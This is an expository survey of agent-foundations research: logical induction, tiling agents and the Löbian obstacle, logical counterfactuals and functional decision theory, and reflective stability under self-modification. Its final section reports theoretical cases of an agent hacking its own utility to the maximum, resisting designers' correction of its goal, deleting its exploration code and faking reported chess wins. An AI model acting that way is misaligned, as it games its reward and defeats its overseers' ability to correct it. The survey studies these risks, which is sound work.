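Academics had studied bounded rationality since the 1950s, long before either theory appeared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon asked in 1955 for an account of behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have. He mostly studied *satisficing*, in which an agent searches until it finds an option that is good enough. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian wanted a standard for designers, and objected in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that satisficing gave no general prescription. They developed *bounded optimality*, under which an agent's program should be the best of all those its machine can run. This standard applies from the first decision, but a program that meets it is generally hard to find. By contrast, the agents of Oesterheld and colleagues are easy to construct but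 reliable only in the limit. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass instead had computation reduce the agent's payoff. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* objects that their approach still requires ordinary probabilities for the results of unfinished computations, and obeying the laws of probability itself takes computation. Logical induction was designed to address this problem.

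### What researchers have built on it

Academic venues accepted both theories. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented a short version of logical induction at TARK, a long-running conference on rationality and knowledge. The paper on bounded inductive rationality appeared there six years later. It is the clearest case of university researchers building on logical induction, but one of its three authors worked at MIRI, so it counts as collaboration and not yet as adoption.

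More recent work consists largely of exposition and proposals. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, connects logical induction with program equilibrium. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need some confidence about what the program will do before it has a proof, and logical induction is one way to supply that confidence. Outside universities, newcomers to safety research have proposed using logical inductors to explain what an action is. For example, if a predictor's beliefs controlled a robot arm, the predictor would learn that some of its beliefs come true because it holds them, and those beliefs could be defined as its actions. So far this is a research plan without theorems, and one obstacle is that nobody knows a good way to approximate a logical inductor with little computation.

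University researchers took one part of logical induction further than the rest: Oesterheld and colleagues turned its competition among efficient programs into a theory of decisions. They could compare the theory with bandit problems and prove a folk theorem about it, so it fitted research that computer scientists were already doing. They left out most of logical induction's account of belief. Their paper lists as an open question whether their criterion can be modified to make an agent's beliefs coherent.

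They also left out the results that mattered most to MIRI's original agenda, which concern a reasoner's beliefs about its own future reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors come to trust their future beliefs in a specific sense. A boundedly rational inductive agent has no such beliefs. It estimates only its next reward and ignores how a choice affects later decisions, which an agent must consider when deciding whether to build a successor.

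## Tiling agents and trust in a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed the problem of building a successor. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove that doing so serves its goal, and one possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule. An agent that rewrites its own code faces the same problem, with its future self as the successor. A design *tiles* if each generation can approve the next without giving up the property in question, much as identical tiles cover a floor.

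MIRI's researchers began with agents that rely on proof because logic already had good tools for self-reference and probability theory didn't, as Abram Demski later explained in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024).

### How the obstacle arises

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and moves a valve only after proving that the pressure will stay within limits. It wants to hand the plant over to a faster program that follows the same rule. Both reason in a theory T, which includes Peano arithmetic and a description of the plant. S(b) means "action b is safe" and □ means "T proves".

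1. The parent reads the child's code and proves that the child acts only on proof: if the child does b, then □S(b).
2. Before building the child, the parent has to prove that whatever the child does is safe: if the child does b, then S(b).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, the parent needs □S(b) → S(b) for every action b.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □S(b) → S(b), then T proves S(b).
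5. T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including opening all the valves at once.

A theory that proves every action safe can't rule out unsafe ones. If T is sound, it doesn't prove the statement in step 3, so the parent can't approve a child that reasons exactly as the parent does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

The parent could avoid step 3 by predicting what the child will do, or by checking each of the child's proofs before the child acts on it. Either would defeat the purpose of building something faster or smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore let the parent reason about all the child's possible actions together, but not predict them one by one.

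An agent can approve a child that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. Let T+1 be T with the extra assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same assumption about T+1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+1 can approve a child that reasons in T, and one that reasons in T+100 can start a line of a hundred descendants. The last descendant reasons in T and can't approve a child that also reasons in T. An agent could trust T+n for every whole number n, but its child would have to reason in one particular T+n, so the line would still be finite.

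The agent also loses some mathematical ability with each step down. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. For any given height of hydra, Peano arithmetic can prove that the player always wins in the end, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. Adding the assumption that its theorems are true makes the general proof possible.

The parent can't simply relax its standard either. Suppose it calls an action acceptable if the action is safe or if T proves the action is acceptable. Then "provably acceptable implies acceptable" is true by definition, so T proves it. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action, however dangerous, is acceptable.

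### Two constructions and their defects

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered two constructions in which agents can keep approving successors forever without their theories falling below a fixed strength. The first uses an endless series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which trusts the next but not itself. The simplest version is inconsistent. Because the theories all have the same form, T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any T₀ proof into a T₁ proof. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

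They repaired this by having each theory Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Checking a particular number is a finite calculation, so each theory can prove the condition it needs, and each agent can approve its child. But T₀ can't prove that the condition holds for every number, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. It therefore can't prove that all its proofs carry over to T₁.

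The drawback is that T₀ proves a false theorem. Adding the statement "the condition holds for every number" to T₀ would bring back the original contradiction. T₀ can prove this, so it also proves that the condition fails for some number. That would mean ZF contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes.

The second construction, *parametric polymorphism*, adds a constant κ, a whole number whose value the theory does not specify. The agent has to prove that its actions are safe for κ steps. Under a new axiom, if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement, the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. A parent that knows its child acts only on proofs of safety for κ steps can conclude that the child's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the parent's own step gives κ steps, so the parent can approve the child.

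Löb's theorem causes no problem here, because the parent doesn't accept exactly the statement the child proved, and because the theory can't prove that κ is above 0. One can also show by induction that the theory is consistent whatever the value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axiom has no effect. If the theory is true when κ is n, so is everything it proves, which is what the axiom requires when κ is n + 1.

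All generations can use the same theory, but it's unclear what κ would mean to an agent. A mathematician outside the system can see that κ may be arbitrarily large, but the agent's proofs cover a number of steps that it can't name or even prove to be more than zero.

### Weaver's reply

Before the end of the year, Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, approached the problem with a theory of his own in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). He had been writing about the logic of justified assertion since at least 2011, and he thanked the participants in a MIRI workshop on reflection for discussing the paper.

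He starts with an easier case, in which a machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems and reasons in the same theory as the machine. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement that would license some action. The machine can now conclude that the statement is provable, but not that it is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

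Weaver's remedy is *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His rules allow one to infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. A theory with these rules can prove that all its own theorems are assertible but not that they are all true, so it avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem. He then adds a rule that if a statement licenses an action, so does the claim that the statement is assertible. This lets the machine act on the assistant's report without seeing the proof.

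The obvious threat to this scheme is the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". If it were true, it would be assertible by the first rule, which contradicts it, so it is false. In classical logic, it would follow that the sentence is assertible, and therefore that a contradiction is assertible too. Weaver avoids this by using intuitionistic logic, in which disproving a statement's negation is not enough to prove the statement. He proves that if the original theory of arithmetic is sound, the enlarged theory does not prove any false statement of arithmetic, or prove that any such statement is assertible.

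Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the second agent to act too, which Weaver admits is much harder. One option is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only as an assistant. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

For the case where the successor must act, Weaver gives each agent a number (κ₁ for the first, κ₂ for the second and so on), each one more than the next. An agent may act if it can prove that success is assertible to the depth of its number. Depth 2, for example, means it is assertible that success is assertible. Because the second agent can act only on a proof to depth κ₂, the first can add one layer to reach depth κ₁ and so approve the second. All the agents reason in the same theory.

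Ordinary whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever, so the κs must be nonstandard. The theory is still consistent, because any single proof uses only finitely many of them. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. The licence is also weaker than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, because an agent proves only that success is assertible many times over, not that it will succeed. Weaver called their constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour, and thought the problem as they posed it probably had no standard solution.

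### A theorem prover that trusts itself, on one assumption

Two years later, *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) turned part of the theory into working software. It implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a theorem prover (a program that checks every step of a formal proof) for a higher-order logic called HOL. Benja Fallenstein was at MIRI and Ramana Kumar was at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory.

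Löb's theorem rules out such a principle unless one assumes something extra. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a *large cardinal* exists, an infinite size so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove there is one. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Use the large cardinal to construct, inside HOL, a model of HOL, which is a mathematical structure in which HOL's axioms are all true.
2. Show in HOL that whatever HOL proves is true in that model.
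3. For the particular statement φ, prove that it means the same inside the model as outside it.
4. Conclude that if φ is provable, it is true in the model, and therefore true.

The third step needed new software, which generates the required proof separately for each φ and can handle statements containing user-defined types and constants. The result doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because HOL with the large cardinal justifies trust only in HOL without it. This is one step of the descending series in which T+1 justifies trust in T. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, they could also implement *model polymorphism*, which Fallenstein devised for programs that replace themselves.

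Fallenstein and Kumar presented the paper at Interactive Theorem Proving 2015, a peer-reviewed conference. According to MIRI, Fallenstein had worried that theory alone would give researchers a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lay. Building the software revealed difficulties that the theory hadn't suggested. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one theorem cover many types of object and is unrelated to model polymorphism. Kumar and Fallenstein next planned to build toy agents inside HOL, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Their code repository, *hol-reflection*, acknowledges the institute's grant programme.

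In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker considering whether to fund MIRI, asked one outside expert and two of its own technical advisers to review the paper anonymously. Soares (2016) published extracts from the reviews, with his replies, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. The outside reviewer thought the project was high-risk but potentially high-reward, and was willing to see its main omission as a natural next step.

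The paper omitted a worked example. It used self-updating programs as its motivation but didn't verify one, and the reviewer warned that the approach might fail at scale in ways nobody could yet predict. The reviewer also noticed a gap that non-experts could easily miss. Fallenstein and Kumar had described a proof system inside HOL, but they didn't seem to have built a program inside HOL to check proofs in that system. Self-updating programs would need such a checker.

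Soares agreed with this assessment. Kumar was leading the follow-up, but progress was slow because HOL itself needed more development. Kumar was well placed to do that work as a major contributor to HOL. MIRI also had an intern attempting similar work in a different kind of programming language, and was advertising a full-time research job on reflection in type theory.

Soares added that MIRI wanted to formalize the idea to check the theory and to steer developers of verification tools towards self-modifying systems. He thought they were unlikely to develop tools for such systems otherwise. He said MIRI did not intend to build AI systems out of theorem provers.

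The follow-up doesn't seem to have led to a lasting research programme. Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators*, eight years after Soares's report, that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. He thought this was partly because researchers expected powerful AI soon, while tiling results were far from offering practical advice that wasn't already obvious.

### The same problem in logics of belief

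Philosophers and game theorists have their own models of agents that reason about themselves. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the most popular of these models run into the Löbian obstacle too. In KD45, perhaps the most common logic of belief, agents believe every theorem and everything that follows from their beliefs. They also believe that they hold the beliefs they do, and they never believe a contradiction. Write B for "the agent believes":

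1. The agent doesn't believe that 0 = 1, so B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is a theorem, because its first half is never true.
2. The agent believes every theorem, so it believes this one: B(B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1).
3. If Löb's theorem holds for belief, it follows that B(0 = 1).

The agent therefore both believes and doesn't believe that 0 = 1, so the logic is inconsistent. S5, the standard logic of knowledge, fails even more simply. It has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Agents know all the axioms, so by Löb's theorem they know every statement, including false ones.

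The argument depends on whether Löb's theorem holds for belief. This requires that the agent can form sentences that refer to its own belief in them, such as "if I believe this sentence, then 0 = 1". The standard logics don't contain such sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people can form them, and that game theory already uses self-reference when it defines common knowledge, roughly as "this is so, and everybody knows this sentence".

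Ahrenbach's second point is weaker than his first. Common knowledge doesn't supply the kind of sentence that Löb's theorem needs, and logicians routinely add it to S5 without producing a contradiction. But he is right that the standard logics wouldn't work for an agent that could form arbitrary sentences about its own beliefs, and he proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

Ahrenbach took the problem partly from Raymond Smullyan, who described it for logicians reasoning about their own beliefs decades before MIRI named the obstacle. Ahrenbach's and Weaver's papers are both preprints, and Ahrenbach's gives no university affiliation. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper is a collaboration with MIRI. Academics therefore didn't entirely ignore the obstacle, but these three papers don't amount to adoption.

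### Trust based on evidence

The Löbian obstacle arises for agents that insist on proof, and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers doubted that real AI systems would. One of them agreed with Paul Christiano, a co-author of the FairBot paper, and argued that the obstacle probably disappears for agents that judge their own reliability from evidence, as people do. The adviser still thought there was a real gap in the theory of proof, and that anyone who considered the matter settled probably hadn't engaged with MIRI's case.

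Suppose an agent checks 1,000 of its past conclusions and finds one mistake. It can expect a successor that uses the same methods on similar questions to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, and it can build the successor if that is accurate enough. It never has to assert that all its conclusions are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a related objection, that proof gives an agent no extra certainty about the outside world. Except in pure mathematics, an agent's proofs have to start from assumed probabilities, including the probability that its memory is reliable. These assumptions are arbitrary, so the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

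Proof may still be useful when an agent rewrites itself many times. If each of 1,000 rewrites independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the agent's goals, the chance that all of them do is 37 per cent. A proof about the method of rewriting could cover every rewrite at once, although it would depend on assumptions about the hardware and the environment.

The second adviser expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. This adviser also suggested two easier solutions. Designers could give the first agent enough trust for some large, finite number of generations, or build agents from modules and let them improve only certain parts.

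Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and found that it didn't help. A finite stock of trust did help in a sense, but nobody at MIRI planned to build these agents. MIRI studied the obstacle to learn why the best existing models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle a reasoner that reasons about itself. He thought rules of thumb wouldn't remove the difficulty either, because a rule that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well.

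Soares conceded most of the first adviser's argument. He agreed that a principled form of probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the obstacle, and observed that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He said MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into a theory, and cited its forthcoming work on logical induction as progress. He thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about making a very capable system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI came first.

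This is a reasonable defence of studying self-trust in general, but it leaves little reason to look for better proof-based constructions. If agents that reason from evidence never face the obstacle, fixing the defects in the 2013 constructions wouldn't make those agents safer.

Avoiding the obstacle is also not enough to show that an agent's design will survive self-modification. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic agents, but notes that he didn't prove that such agents tile. It sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

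In the discussion below *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the proof-based Löbian approach because probabilistic results could be strong enough and their solutions looked much less suspicious. He also thought it better to prove safety properties of a system as a whole than to demand a proof for every action. He still expected Löb-style reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents, but he hoped to replace Löb's theorem there with a related result, Payor's lemma.

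## Logical counterfactuals

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that has no successor to approve and only has to choose between two banknotes. The agent chooses by working out what would happen if it took each note. But a deterministic program that knows its own code may be able to prove which note it will take. Supposing that it takes the other then contradicts what it has proved, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. MIRI wanted a theory of logical counterfactuals that would let an agent draw sensible conclusions from such a supposition.

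### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Write A for the amount it takes and U for the amount it ends up with. The world is a short program that sets U equal to A. The agent knows this program and its own code, and it spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the following form, where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10:

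if A = 5 then U = *x*, and if A = 10 then U = *y*

If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

One would expect it to find a proof only for *x* = 5 and *y* = 10, and so to take the $10. But let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0":

1. Suppose P has a proof. If the agent searches long enough, it finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
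2. Then A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because A isn't 10, and logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's theory can follow this argument, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. P is true, but only because the agent acts on it. The agent never takes the $10, so it never gets evidence against its low estimate of the $10's value, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

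The example looks rigged because the agent needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly. A fairer agent would look for any proof that ranks the two options, starting with the shortest. It would take the $10, because the proof that the $10 is better is very short. But if somebody rewrites the world as a program that does the same thing and is much harder to analyse, that proof gets longer, while the spurious proof that the $5 is better hardly changes and is now the shortest.

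Agent foundations researchers argue that people easily make choices like taking a $10 bill off the table, and that nobody could say what people do that the formal agent doesn't. They don't expect real machines to leave the bill there.

One repair is to have the agent defy any proof that it will take a particular action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers such an agent for a related puzzle. Step 1 fails for this agent because a proof of P no longer guarantees that it takes the $5. If it also finds a proof that it will take the $5, it takes the $10.

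### Adding uncertainty

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. An evidential agent values the $10 by conditioning on taking it, and if the agent is certain that it won't, the calculation divides 0 by 0. Its designers could leave it slightly unsure of its own action, but Soares and Fallenstein (2015) show in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this can produce an equally bad answer. For example, an agent might take the best action only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, it is damaged and would pay a lot for a reset, so it may rate the best action below a worse one.

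Another option is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, at moments it can't predict. Over many similar choices it learns from experience that the $10 is worth more, and Demski and Garrabrant accept that this often works. But it can fail when someone else can predict the agent. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer has read its source code. A random theft may benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single lapse worth punishing, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole habitually. The agent therefore learns the value of stealing unpredictably, which is much higher than the value of stealing habitually.

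### What a theory would have to deliver

Suppose two identical deterministic programs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the program equilibrium literature. Under causal decision theory, each defects, as before. Soares and Fallenstein object that this reasoning includes impossible cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. A satisfactory theory would change both outputs together, so the choice would be between a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

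Exact copies are the easy case. The opponent might instead use another programming language, disguise its code, or do what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. It might contain only a rough model of how the agent behaves, rather than a copy of it. The theory has to specify how much each of these opponents would change if the agent's output were different.

An account of logical counterfactuals also has to say what stays the same. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares two working calculators in different cities, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one showed something other than 7336 because the sum itself was different, the other would show it too. But if both calculators happen to be pink, imagining that one is green changes nothing about the other.

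### Letting a proof search find the copies

Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways to formalize updateless decision theory. The more complete one, which searches for proofs, takes a description of the environment, a list of possible outcomes from best to worst, and a list of policies. Starting with the best outcome, it checks for each policy whether Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent's algorithm selects that policy, the outcome follows. It returns the first policy that passes.

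Suppose a blackmailer who can predict the agent perfectly from its code has a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would hurt the blackmailer too, so he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. If he foresees a refusal, he does not release it, so refusing provably leads to the best outcome, which is to lose nothing. The algorithm therefore refuses. It does not need to be told where in the environment its copies and predictors are, because the proof locates them.

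This algorithm also passes the five-and-ten test. It first looks for an action that provably yields 10. If it found a proof that taking the $5 yields 10, it would take the $5 and get 5, so Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Assuming Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the algorithm takes the $10.

The same spurious reasoning can occur when the algorithm evaluates another program. For example, suppose a program always outputs "low" in a world where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Peano arithmetic proves that this program never outputs "medium", so it also proves that if the program did, the outcome would be 3. The algorithm may therefore report that "medium" is the program's best choice. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a sign that logical implication may be the wrong way to interpret "would".

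Another defect is that the search requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, though the paper accepts this in a definition. The search also needs an outcome that is certain, so it fails when chance is involved. Using probabilities instead would mean conditioning on an output the algorithm never gives, which brings back the division by zero.

Better prediction can hurt the algorithm. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, a person and the algorithm each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number it wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The person reasons that the algorithm will predict any choice and adapt to it, and so writes 9. The algorithm predicts this and writes 1.

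### Functional decision theory and the missing graph

The other formalization uses a causal graph with an extra node for the output of the agent's algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares developed this idea into functional decision theory, under which an agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. A causal agent evaluates an action by setting the node for its physical act and recomputing everything downstream. A functional agent instead sets the node for the function's output, which has arrows to the agent's own act and to any copy or prediction of the agent.

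In Newcomb's problem the prediction therefore changes with the output, and the functional agent takes one box. An evidential agent does too, but the two act differently in the *smoking lesion* problem. There, smoking is imagined to be harmless and pleasant, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A functional agent smokes because the lesion neither computes nor predicts its decision. Soares called using causal graphs for non-causal links a strange way to think about decision theory, but he valued it because it gave one simple rule that does better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and better than evidential decision theory in such medical cases.

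The main objection is that the theory gives no rule for drawing the graph. Judea Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for arrows between computations. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They wanted an operation that makes any sentence true, so that one could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They couldn't define one, so they take the graph as given. Asking "what if I used a different decision function?" doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent would still have to work out what the predictors of its actual function would then predict.

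They reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that assumption may be contradictory. People can also think about how their choices affect what others predict they will do. And an agent only needs to answer narrow questions about its own output.

The mathematical comparison is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so it could be false, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem can prove what it will do. The comparison with everyday reasoning is better evidence that some workable method exists. But unless that method is stated, the agent's choice depends on how someone draws the graph. The agent cooperates if the graph has an arrow from its function to its twin's choice, and otherwise defects.

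### How computer scientists treated the same examples

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) grew out of MIRI's concern with agents that are part of their environment and began at a workshop that MIRI sponsored. It extends both theories to agents that act repeatedly. In its model, a hidden state influences both what the agent does and what happens to it, so the agent's actions can be evidence about that state.

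Evidential decision theory has two versions when an agent acts over several steps. Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats, and the agent may meet a kitten later. It can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent counts its whole plan as evidence, its intention not to stroke the kitten already suggests that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. If it counts only its next action, it sees the doctor. Causal decision theory has one sequential version, because a causal agent never counts its future actions as evidence.

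Everitt and colleagues avoid the five-and-ten problem by assuming that the agent's model gives every action a probability above zero, even though the agent's policy is deterministic. They acknowledge that their causal graphs leave out the logical link between two copies of a program, and conclude that a decision theory for agents inside their environment remains an open problem.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put functional decision theory into the same language as its rivals. A *mechanised* causal graph gives each variable a second node for the mechanism that determines how the variable behaves. The mechanism behind a decision D is the agent's decision rule, R. In Newcomb's problem the predictor responds to R, so an arrow runs from R to the mechanism behind the prediction. The theories then differ in which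 expected utility they maximize:

- Evidential: E[U | D = *d*, observations]
- Causal: E[U | do(D = *d*), observations]
- Functional: E[U | do(R = *r*)], with arrows for logical as well as physical effects

Here "do" means setting a node's value from outside the graph, which cuts the arrows into it. Setting D cuts its link to R, so a causal agent's choice carries no information about the prediction. Setting R instead changes both the decision and the prediction.

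The notation shows that functional decision theory makes two separate changes to causal decision theory. It adds logical arrows, and it is *updateless*, meaning that it chooses a rule without first conditioning on what the agent has seen. The second change matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the larger one only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. Evidential and causal agents would take both, so they usually find it empty, although either would gain by committing itself in advance to taking one. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two changes and compare the resulting theories:

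| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Only the twin case needs logical arrows, and updateless evidential decision theory gets the same result without them. MacDermott and colleagues sharpen the objection about the missing graph by arguing that nobody can say, even in principle, how a functional agent would discover its logical arrows. An evidential agent, by contrast, can learn what it needs by watching similar agents, and a causal agent can run a randomized trial on them. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a probably adequate substitute, since it seems to disagree with the functional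 theory only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

This is a sensible trade-off for analysing systems from outside. It doesn't help an agent that can prove which rule it follows, because conditioning on any other rule again means dividing by zero.

The same puzzles are now used to test language models. Caspar Oesterheld and several co-authors published a set in 2024, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions of this kind. Some ask about attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy that can't see one's choice. Others test understanding, for example by asking whether someone about to face the transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask. An evidential agent might well want one, since it would take both boxes if it saw the money and only one if it couldn't.

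The study measures how similar two models are by how often their answers match. Random answers would match about 34 per cent of the time. The study uses this match rate in place of the logical connection between two programs. The rate is easy to measure, but two models that agree on a quiz may still act differently in a game.

### Bypassed more than ignored

In 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy* published a paper on functional decision theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Ben Levinstein and MIRI's Nate Soares. Philosophers also have their own literature on reasoning from impossible suppositions, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite but don't build on. In computer science, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) is an isolated attempt to test the theory by simulation.

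Work from 2026 still concentrates on Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that causal and evidential agents both misdescribe the problem's causal structure. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyzes the problem concretely and cites functional decision theory. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) comes closest to the question of how an agent can reason about an act it has not yet chosen. It answers that the agent's model exists before the act and helps to cause it, so the agent can condition on an act within the model while the real act is still undetermined. It then ranks decision theories by the expected utility of following each one.

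That ranking takes an outside view, in which a researcher compares different agents in the same situation. Demski and Garrabrant had already explained why the problem seems to vanish from this view. Anyone who can swap one agent for another has already divided the world into the agent and its surroundings, and Demski and Garrabrant regard making that division as most of the problem. Computer scientists usually start with the division already made, marking the agent's place with a node labelled "decision". This let them use MIRI's examples and compare its decision theory with others without addressing how an agent inside the world could make the division itself.

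## Reflective stability without proofs

An agent that is part of the world it acts on can also act on itself, for example by rewriting its own code. A decision rule is *reflectively stable* if an agent that follows it would keep it when free to switch to any other rule. A goal is reflectively stable if an agent that pursues it would choose to keep pursuing it. An agent can have a stable goal and an unstable rule, because it may want a new rule that serves its goal better.

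Causal decision theory is unstable in this way. Suppose a causal agent learns on Monday that a Newcomb predictor, which is right 99 per cent of the time, will study it on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. If the agent keeps its rule, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If it rewrites itself on Monday to take only the opaque box, the predictor will see the new code on Tuesday, and the agent can expect $990,000. The rewrite causes the more favourable prediction, so the agent counts the gain under its own causal rule and rewrites itself.

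Under the new rule, the agent would take one box from the first predictor but both from a second predictor that had already studied it on Sunday. Nothing the agent did on Monday could change the second prediction, so it would have no reason to give up the extra $1,000. An updateless agent takes one box from each and has no reason to rewrite itself, provided that predictors respond only to what it would do. It would want to switch if, for example, a predictor paid a million dollars to any agent that abandoned updateless decision theory.

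### Three ways to value the future

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would protect their goals, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a theorem and found cases where it fails. All four authors were at the Australian National University, and the work grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series.

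In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to the maximum of 1 forever, whatever happens on the board. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future:

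- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its own actions as if its policy could not change.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts what its altered self would do.

Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.5 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 once it has stopped caring, and that each step counts 90 per cent as much as the one before. A constant reward is then worth ten times its amount per step. These are the values from the step after the command:

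| Agent | Keeping the goal | Typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may wreck itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in all the situations it reaches. Installing a policy that would do worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent doesn't install it.

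Everitt and colleagues list the drawbacks of this stability. A realistic agent resists designers who want to correct a badly specified goal. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it may turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. It may also delete the part of its program that makes it explore. And the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to report wins that never happened.

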